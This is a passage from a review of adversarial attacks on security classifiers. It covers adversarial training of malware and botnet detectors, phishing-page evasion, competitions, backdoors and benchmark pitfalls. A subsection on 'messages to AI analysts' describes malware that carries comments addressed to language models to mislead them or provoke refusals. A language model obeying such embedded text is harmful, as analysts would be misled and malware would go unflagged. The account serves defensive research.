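The results don't contradict the earlier inequality between white-box and black-box attacks, because MalGuise's local changes can fall outside PGD's limit. The two attacks differ both in what the attacker knows and in the changes they make, so the experiment can't show which difference kept the protection from carrying over. Testing a white-box attacker restricted to MalGuise's changes would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

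Li and colleagues propose running two detectors, one trained on each attack, and flagging a file if either does, so an attacker would have to evade both. But if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%.

### Where cheap training worked and where it failed

Dyrmishi and colleagues had already found a case in which training on unrealistic examples completely stopped a realistic attack. They trained neural networks to recognise traffic from three botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and hardened them by training on PGD examples, none of which obeyed the rules that real traffic follows. They tested the networks with FENCE, the attack that keeps related traffic features consistent. For the Neris botnet, PGD training cut FENCE's success rate from 100% to zero. Training on FENCE examples did no better and reduced performance on ordinary traffic slightly more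 than PGD training did.

The same approach failed on Windows malware. The classifier was a random forest, and the realistic attack was AIMED, a black-box method that alters programs and runs them to check that they still work. Training on PGD examples made almost no difference, even with four times as many examples. Training on 1,500 AIMED examples was very effective, and it also raised accuracy on ordinary files from 90.6% to 91.2%.

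| Classifier and realistic attack | Attack success before hardening | After training on PGD | After training on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detector (Neris), FENCE | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest for Windows malware, AIMED | 23.8% | 23.2% | 4.8% |
| AdvDA, MalGuise | 12.9% | 10.2% to 15.0% | 3.2% to 5.1% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the directions in which the attacks move their examples. They compared these directions using the cosine, as Demontis and colleagues did for gradients. For the botnets, the cosine between PGD's and FENCE's changes averaged 0.88 to 0.97, so the two attacks moved traffic in nearly the same direction. On Neris, both also changed the same feature most, a count of bytes sent from one port. For the Windows malware, the cosine between PGD's and AIMED's changes was only 0.39.

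The attacks also moved files by very different distances. The researchers divided how far each attack moved a file by the distance to the nearest file that the classifier correctly labelled harmless. This ratio averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED, though a few extreme files may have inflated AIMED's average. There is little reason to expect that training a classifier to resist tiny changes in one direction would help it resist much larger changes in another.

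This explanation fits AdvDA too, since PGD changes every pixel a little and MalGuise changes a few regions a lot. It also fits Zaro's finding that making altered traffic flows consistent barely changed how many of them neural networks caught. But direction and distance can't explain every result. When Dyrmishi and colleagues tested text classifiers, the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved examples in similar directions (cosines of about 0.9) and by similar distances. Yet training on the unrealistic examples, which covered a smaller range of possibilities, gave only part of the protection.

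Another possible cause of the malware result is that many of the PGD examples didn't fool the random forest. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers computed those examples on a separate neural network. However, they also tried a search method that needs no gradients, and training on its examples didn't help either, even when the examples satisfied known rules about the file's features.

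The botnet result also gives only limited support for white-box testing, because the experiment didn't include an attacker who lacks the model. FENCE follows the model's gradient just as PGD does, so the result shows that an unrealistic white-box attack can stand in for a more realistic white-box attack.

### White-box training with working programs

Defenders can also use their full knowledge of the model but make only changes that leave a program working. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) did this for MalConv with three white-box attacks: one replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves code within the program, and the third adds bytes at the end.

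One pass through the training data with the first attack would have taken about 31 years at the attack's original speed. The researchers used faster code, stopped each attack early and spread the work over 13 servers, which reduced a pass to between one and ten days. They then tested the hardened models with full-length attacks on 100 malicious files.

| Attack used for training and testing | Success before | Lowest success after |
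|---|---|---|
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 6% |
| Moving code | 90% | 5% |
| Adding bytes | 84% | 30% |

Gradients made the training much more effective. The code-moving attack still succeeded 78% of the time when Lucas and colleagues moved code at random during training, but its success rate fell to 13% when they used the gradient to choose the moves. Generating the examples this way took at most 20% longer. So white-box knowledge can help a defender even against attacks that don't rely on it.

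Training a model against one attack gave some protection against the others. Training on moved code cut the share of byte-adding attacks that got through from 84% to about 65%. Training on replaced instructions helped much less against the other two attacks. Lucas and colleagues think protection carries over better when attacks use similar techniques, such as inserting blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the model.

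They also trained the model on files that wouldn't run, made by changing the bytes that most affected its output. This cut the success rates of the three real attacks by between 16% and 36%, so unrealistic examples gave some protection here, unlike in the experiments with AIMED and MalGuise. But it also reduced detection of unaltered malware the most. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the detection rate fell from 96% to 86%, compared with about 95% after training on moved code and 91% after training on all three real attacks.

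These losses are much smaller than AdvDA's fall from 70.3% to 31.3% when its training included altered versions of both old and new malware. One reason may be that Lucas and colleagues gave MalConv equal numbers of original and altered files, while Li and colleagues replaced the older malware with its altered versions, so their detector no longer learned from the originals.

All three attacks on MalConv were white-box. The Android study by McFadden and colleagues also tested hardened classifiers against an attacker who didn't know the model. Their attack program, REPLICANT, adds pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones. In each of 15 rounds of hardening, they trained a new copy of REPLICANT's white-box version to evade the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the altered apps that copy produced during training.

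Before hardening, the black-box version of REPLICANT evaded the classifiers 93.9% of the time on average over the test period, and afterwards only 0.4%. White-box training thus protected the classifiers against a black-box attacker who could make the same changes. Together with the results for AdvDA and the random forest, this suggests that a defence's success depends mostly on whether its training covers the changes real attackers make, and much less on whether those attackers know the model.

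The 0.4% figure is probably too favourable to the defence, because the attack programs in this test didn't learn from the hardened classifiers. In a separate test, white-box attackers that did learn from them succeeded 9.9% of the time.

### How far the protection extends

Two white-box attacks that make the same kinds of change can still give different impressions of a classifier. McFadden and colleagues compared training with REPLICANT to training with Pierazzi and colleagues' method, which always adds the piece of harmless code that seems to lower the score most.

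| Classifiers trained on | Success of white-box REPLICANT | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The gap for the random forest was even larger than these averages suggest. After training on the older attack, it let through only 7.8% of that attack's apps but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A defender who tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it nearly secure. McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of combinations it tries while it learns, whereas the older method keeps returning to a few.

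Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the classifiers' average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years, the hardened classifiers averaged 29.5%, slightly above the originals' 26.7%. Both averages are poor because apps and malware change and none of these classifiers were updated.

Retraining can weaken a hardened classifier's defence. When the researchers retrained hardened classifiers each month on 400 newly labelled apps, the three-year average F1 score rose to 47.9%, but the black-box attacker's success rate also rose, from 0.4% to 20.6%. Adding new adversarial examples to every update kept the attacker's success rate at 0.8%, with an average F1 score of 49.0%. Vendors therefore have to include hardening in their regular updates, which adds to its cost.

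Changes that a classifier wasn't trained on are a more serious problem. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened classifiers using only half of the available pieces of harmless code. A white-box attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with access to all the pieces. The attacker didn't need a new technique, because the new pieces also came from harmless apps. Even following the rule of training on every change an attacker can make protects a classifier only until attackers find more.

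Lucas and colleagues report a milder result for Windows programs. They took the model trained on all three attacks and tested it on changes that were not in its training data, such as renaming a file's sections. It caught 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original model.

### The same examples with the wrong labels

Adversarial training also depends on correct labels. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes two large collections of Windows malware altered to evade classifiers. It reports that retraining, used as a poisoning attack, raised an evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%.

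A classifier trained without altered files passed 26.1% of altered malicious files as benign. It passed 92.8% after retraining on data in which altered malware, all labelled as benign, made up 0.5%. When the added files were labelled correctly, the evasion rate generally fell below 26.1%. It still fell when a tenth of the labels were wrong, but rose when a fifth were.

The improvement with correct labels is limited evidence of robustness. The same generators produced the training and test files, nobody adapted the test files to the retrained classifier, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered programs still ran.

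The experiment is more useful as a warning to vendors who collect evasive malware and label it automatically. If a file also fools the classifier that assigns the labels, it enters the training data labelled as harmless. Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage, because the poisoned classifier's F1 score on unaltered files stayed at 0.996.

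## What attackers are seen to do

Vendors need to know what changes attackers make before they can train a classifier on them. Some of the best public evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's login page to collect passwords. Anyone who opens a phishing page can compare it with the real one, whereas the changes in a malicious file are mostly invisible.

### Phishing pages that a detector nearly missed

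Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, about 9,000 pages scored so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used tricks that are decades old. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an entry in an online collection of attacks on AI systems, lists 11 of them. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). The counts for all 11 total 147, so many pages probably combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model, and some of the blurred or cropped logos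 may be the result of careless copying.

According to the same entry, the pages got past the model that compares a page's appearance with real brands, but other parts of the company's system caught them. Advocates of studying whole systems would expect this. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) call the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning phishing that the detector missed. That probably overstates the attackers' success, since Apruzzese and colleagues describe the pages only as uncertain cases that went to experts.

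Yuan and colleagues also tested whether evasive phishing pages fool people. Their participants, who knew that the study was about phishing, recognised the evasive pages from 2022 more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so attackers who used these tricks may have lost some victims. But when the researchers made four kinds of change to get pages past a detector of their own, only the pages with added typing errors were clearly easier to spot. The other three kinds fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did.

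The 2022 sample contains only pages near the decision boundary, so it could miss attacks that used gradients. An attacker who had computed gradients could have pushed a page's score far into the benign range, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files in 2013, and no expert would then have looked at the page. The sample shows that crude tricks were common among the borderline cases, but not what was in the pages that passed easily.

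### Winning a competition without gradients

Competitions are another source of evidence, because the organisers can see every attempt. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes one that the company helped to run. Contestants had to get 10 phishing pages past 7 models without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Each success earned a point, and the number of queries decided ties.

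Four of the nine entrants scored the full 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The entrant in last place used 110,222 and scored 3 points. A complete solution needed at least 70 queries, so the winners, who used 320, made at most 250 for experiments across the seven models they had to beat. Measuring a single gradient from one model's scores takes two queries per feature.

The winning team, from Kaspersky, first considered training a copy of the models. But a rival had already scored full marks with 343 queries, and CUJO AI says the need to use so few ruled out the standard attacks. The team instead disguised each page's code and mixed in passages from the Bible, which gave the file a more natural distribution of characters. The third-placed contestant combined the phishing pages with a harmless page that all seven models accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues, who analysed the competition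 data, say the team and this contestant relied only on their expertise.

The organisers' own testers knew something about how the system worked, but this didn't help much, as they still needed about 5,000 queries for a full score.

The competition shows that skilled people can evade unfamiliar models quickly by guessing well. It doesn't show what they would do with a copy of the model, because no contestant had one. The scoring also discouraged methods that need many queries, which someone testing files on their own computer could use without penalty.

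### Later phishing data

The competition took place in 2021 and the company's data are from 2022. A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), extends the record by only a year. The researchers collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and ran them through detectors from the research literature. They then reviewed 6,000 of the pages the detectors missed by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

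For the four of the six detectors that rely on logos, visible changes such as a missing logo or added text accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. Some of these changes may not have been deliberate. An outdated logo was the most common change for two of the detectors, and a phisher could easily have copied an old page without thinking about detection.

The remaining misses had logos close to the real ones. Most scored a little below the similarity the detector required for a match. The detector Phishpedia, for example, required 0.83, and 190 of the 206 such pages analysed for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues, who did the analysis, think this could be a sign of adversarial manipulation.

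This is weak evidence, because every missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and a slightly imperfect copy of a logo would naturally score close to it. For another detector, PhishZoo, the range was 0 to 40 and the threshold was 40, so the range included every possible miss. The attackers also couldn't have tuned their pages to these exact models, which the researchers had retrained. A better test would take a detector in real use and compare the number of pages just below its threshold with the number just above. A sharp excess just below would suggest that attackers were adjusting their pages to that detector.

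Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, which helps to explain why real attackers use simple tricks. They put the altered logos on copies of well-known sites, gave the copies misspelled web addresses, and measured how many Phishpedia detected:

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Small changes computed with PGD, a gradient attack | 58.3% |
| Text changed to upper or lower case | 35.6% |
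| Blurred | 32.2% |
| Removed | 11.4% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because people would hardly notice PGD's changes, while anyone who looks can see that a logo is missing. But a phisher who will accept a slightly odd page can do better with an image editor than with a gradient-based attack.

### Messages to AI analysts

Since 2025, some malware authors have also tried to mislead the language models that help security staff analyse suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples come from four malware families, and each contains text addressed to an AI system.

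The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the file as harmless and says it only generates prime numbers, though the file contains no code that does this. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so this one could only influence a person or program inspecting the file. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

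*GuardBreaker* (September 2026), by the antivirus company ESET, describes a different approach, which the company found and named. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, attacked a target in Ukraine using a malicious script with a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that a language model would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET also cites a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can consider at once.

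Attackers can write such text without knowing anything about the model that will read the file, or whether one will. They rely on weaknesses that many language models share. A model receives the analyst's question and the contents of the file together, and may treat part of the file as an instruction. Attackers also rely on many models' refusal of dangerous requests. They usually get no feedback. In the terms used earlier, this is a black-box attack without queries.

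In tests reported by Fetterman, the best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of runs. That success rate would be useful for techniques that take a minute to copy, but it may not hold against products in use. There seems to be no public evidence that a real attack of this kind has defeated a named product. ESET calls GuardBreaker an attempt, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports identify no model or product that GuardBreaker got past.

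The outcome would also depend on how the rest of the system handles a refusal. The trick works if software treats a refusal as a sign that the file is clean, but the comment draws attention to the malware if every refused file goes to a person. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable for a model to act on it, so defenders can search for it too.

These cases are evidence that attackers respond to machine learning, and none of them needed a model's gradients to do so. Some guessed how AI analysis worked, copied one another, and adapted soon after defenders began to use it.

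McBroom (2026) looked more broadly at attackers' use of AI in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, a report for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The 405 samples include malware written by language models, malware that runs them, and malware that only borrows the name of an AI brand. Only 12 appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products blocked all of them. The rest were mostly experiments, security tests and researchers' submissions. McBroom concludes that AI changes how attackers write their code but doesn't change how the code runs or help it evade detection.

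This suggests that few of the attackers Unit 42 could see were using AI in the malware itself, but it is weak evidence about whether attackers use gradients. Someone who used a stolen model to choose a few bytes to change would produce a file with no trace of AI, so there would be no reason to include it in this collection.

### Why an empty record proves little

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They published this by early 2023, and the database has since grown. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still cited the earlier finding as a reason to consider gradient attacks impractical against a NIDS, but they didn't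 report a new search.

Incident databases depend on what people choose to make public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of studies based on them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the published totals, including 362 incidents in 2025, severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. A security vendor, for example, has reason not to announce that its classifier failed. Journalists may also report an attack as ransomware without learning that a classifier had classified the file as benign.

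A gradient attack appears in the record only if someone notices it, works out how the attacker made the file, and publishes the finding. An invented example comparing gradient attacks with phishing pages that use blurred logos shows how much the second step matters. It assumes that each attack has the same independent chance of reaching the record.

| | Gradient attack (invented) | Blurred logo (invented) |
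|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone notices the attack | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that they identify the method | 5% | 100% |
| Chance that they publish it | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that one attack reaches the record | 0.25% | 5% |
| Chance that 100 attacks leave no record | 78% | 0.6% |

With these numbers, at least one of 100 attacks using blurred logos would almost certainly become public, but probably none of 100 gradient attacks would. We should therefore expect the public record to be full of simple tricks even if some attackers do compute gradients.

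The absence of reports is better evidence against widespread use. If there had been 2,000 gradient attacks, the chance of seeing no reports would be less than 1%. But this assumes that investigators identify the method 5% of the time, which is a guess. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 61%.

Successful evasion can also go unnoticed. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. The messages could be studied only because recipients had recognised and reported them. Malware that passes a scanner has no such recipient to report it, and a program that quietly steals files may run for months before anyone looks for it.

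The second step is difficult because a finished file doesn't show how its author chose the changes. A search that tries random changes and keeps the best could produce the same bytes as a gradient attack. Talos can find text addressed to AI systems by searching for readable sentences, but that search wouldn't detect a few altered bytes.

None of this is evidence that gradient attacks are happening. There are good reasons to think they are rare, including the effort they take and the success of simpler methods. But the claim in the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the evidence for it, and its authors seem to agree. Near the end of the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

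### Evidence that could reveal gradient use

The most convincing evidence would come from attackers' own computers, such as a copy of a vendor's extracted model stored with code that computes gradients and files made with that code. Police sometimes seize criminals' servers, and security companies sometimes get access to their tools. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) studied how criminals use AI, using logs Talos had collected from attackers' computers of what they typed into coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. Similar logs could show someone asking an assistant to extract a classifier from a product or write a gradient attack against it. They would not record attackers who ran an AI model privately or wrote the code themselves.

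Vendors could also look for statistical signs of a gradient attack in files that evaded them. Such attacks tend to make a few efficient changes, as the one by Scano and colleagues on Android malware did. A vendor could check whether the unusual parts of a file are the ones its own model is most sensitive to, and whether they affect its model much more than other vendors' models. If so, that would suggest the attacker had studied that vendor's product. It wouldn't prove that they had used gradients, because an attacker could find the same weak points by patiently testing files against a bought copy.

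If the classifier runs on the vendor's servers, query logs could help distinguish attackers who have a copy of the model from those who search by trial and error. Trial and error requires submitting many similar files, while an attacker with a copy can test changes privately and submit only one. If a file evaded the classifier with changes that closely fitted the model, and no similar files had come before it, the vendor would have reason to suspect that the model had leaked. However, an attacker with a good surrogate could produce the same pattern, and a scanner on the attacker's own disconnected computer leaves the vendor no logs.

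## Research gaps left by methods carried over from vision

Rosenberg and colleagues ended their 2021 survey with a list of attacks and defences that researchers had tried on image models but not, as far as they knew, on security products. Some entries were already out of date when the survey appeared, and later work has covered others. Most of the gaps arose because methods built for image models, which read a fixed-size grid of numbers, don't carry over easily to programs and traffic.

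### Backdoors

A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that teaches a model to misclassify only inputs that carry a secret mark, called the trigger. The model classifies all other inputs normally, so its owner's tests don't reveal the backdoor. In image research, the trigger could be a small rectangle added to a picture. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied the method in security. They imagined a government hacking group using a backdoor to get its malware past a classifier that still caught everyone else's malware.

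A backdoor trigger for an image classifier can be as simple as a rectangle pasted onto a picture, but a malware author needs one that shows up in the features without breaking the program. The malware author must also get files containing the trigger into the vendor's training data.

Researchers have since studied backdoors in malware and network classifiers. Li and colleagues, who hardened the detector AdvDA, mention backdooring among the known attacks on malware detectors. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) poisons models of network traffic by putting the trigger in the traffic itself, whereas some earlier attacks assumed access to the program that computes the features. The poisoning experiment in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* also came close to a backdoor. The poisoned classifier let most altered malware through but still did well on unaltered files, so traces left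 by the altering tools may have acted as an unintended trigger.

Defences may be harder to carry over. One image defence, by Gao and colleagues (2019), disturbs a picture in many random ways and records the labels. An ordinary picture's label keeps changing, while a picture with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label. The defence measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of disturbed copies that get label i. With a thousand labels, H can reach almost 10 bits. A malware classifier has two labels, so H can't exceed 1 bit, and an ordinary harmless program might keep the label "benign" through nearly every disturbance. A low H would then be weak evidence of a trigger.

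### Stealing security models

Rosenberg and colleagues also wrote that attackers had so far stolen only image models, not malware classifiers or other security models. This was already wrong, because Liang and colleagues had recovered the algorithm and parameters of Chrome's phishing detector in 2016, and Rosenberg's own survey cites Skylight Cyber's work on Cylance. Rigaki and Garcia have since used antivirus products' verdicts to build imitations of them, as has AVHunter.

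Image services suited this research because many return the scores an attacker needs to work out a simple model's weights, while a malware scanner usually returns only a verdict.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe how image researchers learned a network's architecture from side channels, such as its response time, its memory use, or the electromagnetic radiation from the device that ran it. In 2025, Ennaji and colleagues proposed an attack on a NIDS that uses signals of this general kind to infer how the detector reacts to traffic, rather than to learn its architecture. Side channels seem unnecessary against a scanner on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can inspect the program directly. They would be more useful against a device that an attacker can buy but not easily open, such as a sealed firewall.

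### Computing time and software flaws

Some attacks are meant to exhaust a classifier's computing resources instead of causing misclassifications. Rosenberg and colleagues describe "sponge examples", inputs that take 10 to 200 times as many resources to classify as ordinary ones. They expected malware authors to produce something similar, such as a program that takes very long to scan. If one file in a hundred took 100 times the usual computation, the average per file would be 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 times the usual amount, so a vendor would need about twice as many servers.

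A security model may itself be hard to slow down. EMBER's decision trees make a limited number of comparisons for each file, and Magika reads 1,536 bytes regardless of the file's length. The work done before the model runs varies much more. Image services usually resize pictures to fixed dimensions, but programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, and software has to parse them to extract the features the model uses.

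A vendor can limit how much of a file the scanner reads, but the scanner then misses anything past the limit. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a harmless 100-megabyte program with malicious code inserted near the end. If the scanner cuts the file short to fit the model, the model receives the same input for the harmless and infected versions. Anyone testing a scanner should therefore measure the slowest scan an attacker can cause, and check whether the product lets a file through or holds it when the scan times out.

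An attacker may also exploit a bug in the software that runs the model. Xiao and colleagues (2018) found vulnerabilities in the neural network frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Stevens and colleagues (2017) found others in tools including Malheur, which groups malware by behaviour. Such bugs can crash a classifier, give an attacker control of it, or change its answer even though the model's parameters are sound.

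Rosenberg and colleagues said nobody had demonstrated attacks on malware classifiers that exploit bugs in their code. The gap was narrower than that suggests, since such bugs had been found in Malheur, a malware analysis tool. Image researchers had little reason to look for them because they were studying the model. A white-box test of the model would miss these bugs too, so finding them takes ordinary security testing of the code.

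### Several kinds of feature at once

Pixels are all about equally easy to change, so image researchers could ignore differences in how hard features are to modify. Security classifiers, however, often combine features that are easy to change with others that are harder. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a phishing detector that uses both a page's address and properties of the server hosting it.

Suppose a phishing page scores 1.0 above the threshold of such a detector, and the attacker has three options:

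| Change (invented) | Fall in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the page to an old, trusted domain | 1.2 | $200 |
| Rewrite the page's text | 0.7 | $10 |
| Use a different address | 0.5 | $10 |

Suppose a phisher can lower a page's score on a phishing classifier by the same amount either by buying an old domain for $200 or by making two other changes for $20 in total. An attack that minimised the number of changes would choose the domain, but a phisher would choose the two cheaper changes. A defender who counted changes would think the page was harder to disguise if evasion took two changes instead of one, even though the two cost less here.

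Rosenberg and colleagues proposed combining each feature's effect on the score with the difficulty of changing it. The cost estimates for Twitter spam and the matrix that Scano and colleagues built for Android apps each solve part of this problem, but neither provides a single unit of effort for bytes, API calls and domain names.

### Working samples and defences that attackers know

The survey predicted that security would follow image research, where attacks on real objects came several years after attacks on lists of numbers. It predicted that attackers would add content to a sample, change only what they could safely change, or transform the whole file, for example by packing it. This has largely happened for malware, where MalGuise and the attack by Scano and colleagues both alter real programs.

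The survey recommended that defences use the rules of each file format. An image defence might reduce colour depth from 24 bits to 8 to remove small changes, while a defence for Windows programs could check whether content is where it belongs. Some attacks had copied strings from a program's list of imports to the end of the file, where they make little sense. A rule against this would catch those attacks, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes several tools that put harmless content in a new section instead.

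Rosenberg and colleagues wanted defences to be tested against attackers who know how they work. One of their own defences uses several networks that each process part of a program's sequence of API calls. They suggested that an attacker could beat it by continuing to change the sequence after the first network's classification changed. Tests of Gmail's file-type model and of hardened Android classifiers have since used attackers who adapt to the defence.

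### What studies of network attacks assumed

Network research has been slower to change. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), in the published version of *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tabulated 39 attack scenarios from papers up to March 2021. Sorting their entries by year gives these counts:

| Assumption or method | Up to 2018 (10 scenarios) | 2019 (13) | 2020 to March 2021 (16) | All 39 |
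|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the features and the model | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Changes made only to feature values | 10 | 10 | 14 | 34 |
| Unlimited queries | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| No check that altered traffic stays valid and malicious | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| KDD99 data | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

The data used in attack research improved quickly. By 2020, researchers had almost stopped using KDD99, a 1999 collection that Apruzzese and colleagues call outdated and widely deprecated. But the share of scenarios that assumed the attacker had full knowledge rose from 30% to 56%.

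The table also shows that the two main complaints about these studies, that they assume full attacker knowledge and that they don't check whether altered traffic is valid, often apply to the same scenarios. Only 3 of the 17 full-knowledge scenarios checked that the altered traffic stayed valid, compared with 14 of the other 22. A white-box result from this period may therefore be a poor guide to real attacks mainly because the traffic was impossible, regardless of what the attacker knew. The check itself was often limited, since 12 of the 17 scenarios that passed it across both groups still changed only feature values.

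*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found the same problems. In one study it reviewed, standard gradient attacks produced values such as negative packet sizes, and the researchers set the invalid fields to zero. This removes the obvious error but doesn't make the traffic possible. The review also found that several black-box attacks depended on querying the target, which it describes as unlikely in practice, and that papers often didn't explain how an attacker would get a suitable surrogate.

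Newer reviews suggest only partial change. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) selected 50 of 150 papers on attacks and defences from 2020 to 2025. It emphasises gradient attacks and attacks that use generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one learns to produce convincing fakes) because they are so common. It still calls for tests that use real attacks and modern data. elShehaby and Matrawy's review of attacks since 2022 found that most assume too powerful an attacker. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) still lists the old KDD99 dataset and its revised version, NSL-KDD, alongside newer ones. Measuring the change precisely would require grading recent papers by the same criteria as the 2021 table.

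*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (June 2026) tests neural networks against an attacker who has full knowledge of them and changes only feature values, and it calls this a standard protocol. It limits each change to 0.1 on a normalised scale and describes the result as a modest change in traffic, but for a feature that ranges from 0 to 120 seconds, a change of 0.1 would be 12 seconds.

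*PLAA* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows neither the features nor the model, and requires altered traffic that real network activity could produce. This attacker knows less than the one Apruzzese and colleagues considered most realistic, who can guess some of the features.

### What vision benchmarks leave out

Image benchmarks usually report accuracy over classes of similar size, but in security, harmless inputs vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a network intrusion detection system processes a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and detects 95 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At 0.01%, with the same detection rate, about half would be. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarizes ten common pitfalls from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, including neglect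 of this imbalance.

A lower false-alarm rate also helps the attacker. The original EMBER model caught over 98.2% of malware at a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its developers claimed only about 93% at a rate below 0.1%. The files it still catches may also be easier to disguise. Against the invented malware classifier, the one-step attack needed ε above 0.1. If the vendor raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3 to reduce false alarms, ε above 0.04 would be enough. A robustness figure measured at one false-alarm rate may therefore greatly overstate the robustness of a product that runs at a lower one.

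Image researchers can usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, because the objects in their images don't change to avoid detection. Shuffling a year of malware would let a classifier train on December's files and then be tested on March's. The same mistake can make a surrogate look better than it should, if the simulated attacker trains it on files that didn't exist when the target was released. Li and colleagues avoided this by testing AdvDA on each following month.

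They also reported that the version of AdvDA that best resisted MalGuise took 76.8 times the usual training effort. For products that scan files or traffic as they arrive, the time per input often matters more than training time. One image defence that Rosenberg and colleagues describe generates several artificial versions of each input and classifies the one closest to the original. A NIDS with 20 microseconds for each flow couldn't use this defence if it needed ten versions and each took 5 microseconds to generate.

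Image researchers also use shared benchmarks to compare attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks attack programs by how reliably they find, within a limited number of queries, the smallest change that fools a model. Such a ranking is of little use for malware, where attackers can add a megabyte as easily as a byte and so have little need to keep their changes small.

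*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* is a step towards a benchmark for security. Its public collections contain nearly 78,000 altered Windows programs, and 98.35% of those in the larger collection evade EMBER. However, EMBER detected only 42.1% of that collection's original programs. The researchers kept altered versions of programs that EMBER had already missed, so much of the evasion may not be due to the alterations.

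The same paper reports a more serious problem with relying on one target. A program trained to evade EMBER did so 53.84% of the time, but it evaded commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. A version that made random changes evaded the commercial products 11.65% of the time. In an earlier study, a trained program reduced the median number of VirusTotal scanners that flagged a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, while random changes reduced it to 16. A benchmark should therefore include several products and always compare an attack with random changes.

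Vendors can also pass a test that uses a fixed collection of files by training on those files. A better benchmark would add attack programs that adapt to each new classifier and check that every altered program still works. EMBER2024 is a useful supplement because it includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. These are real examples of evasion, but the set has no unaltered originals that would show what made them hard to detect.

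*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) points to TabularBench, a benchmark for tabular data, including network features, which removes adversarial examples that break known rules. For network traffic, a benchmark would also need to show that some sequence of packets produces the altered values. The most convincing way to show this is to run the attack between real machines and record what happens.

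### Threat models for a scanner and a NIDS

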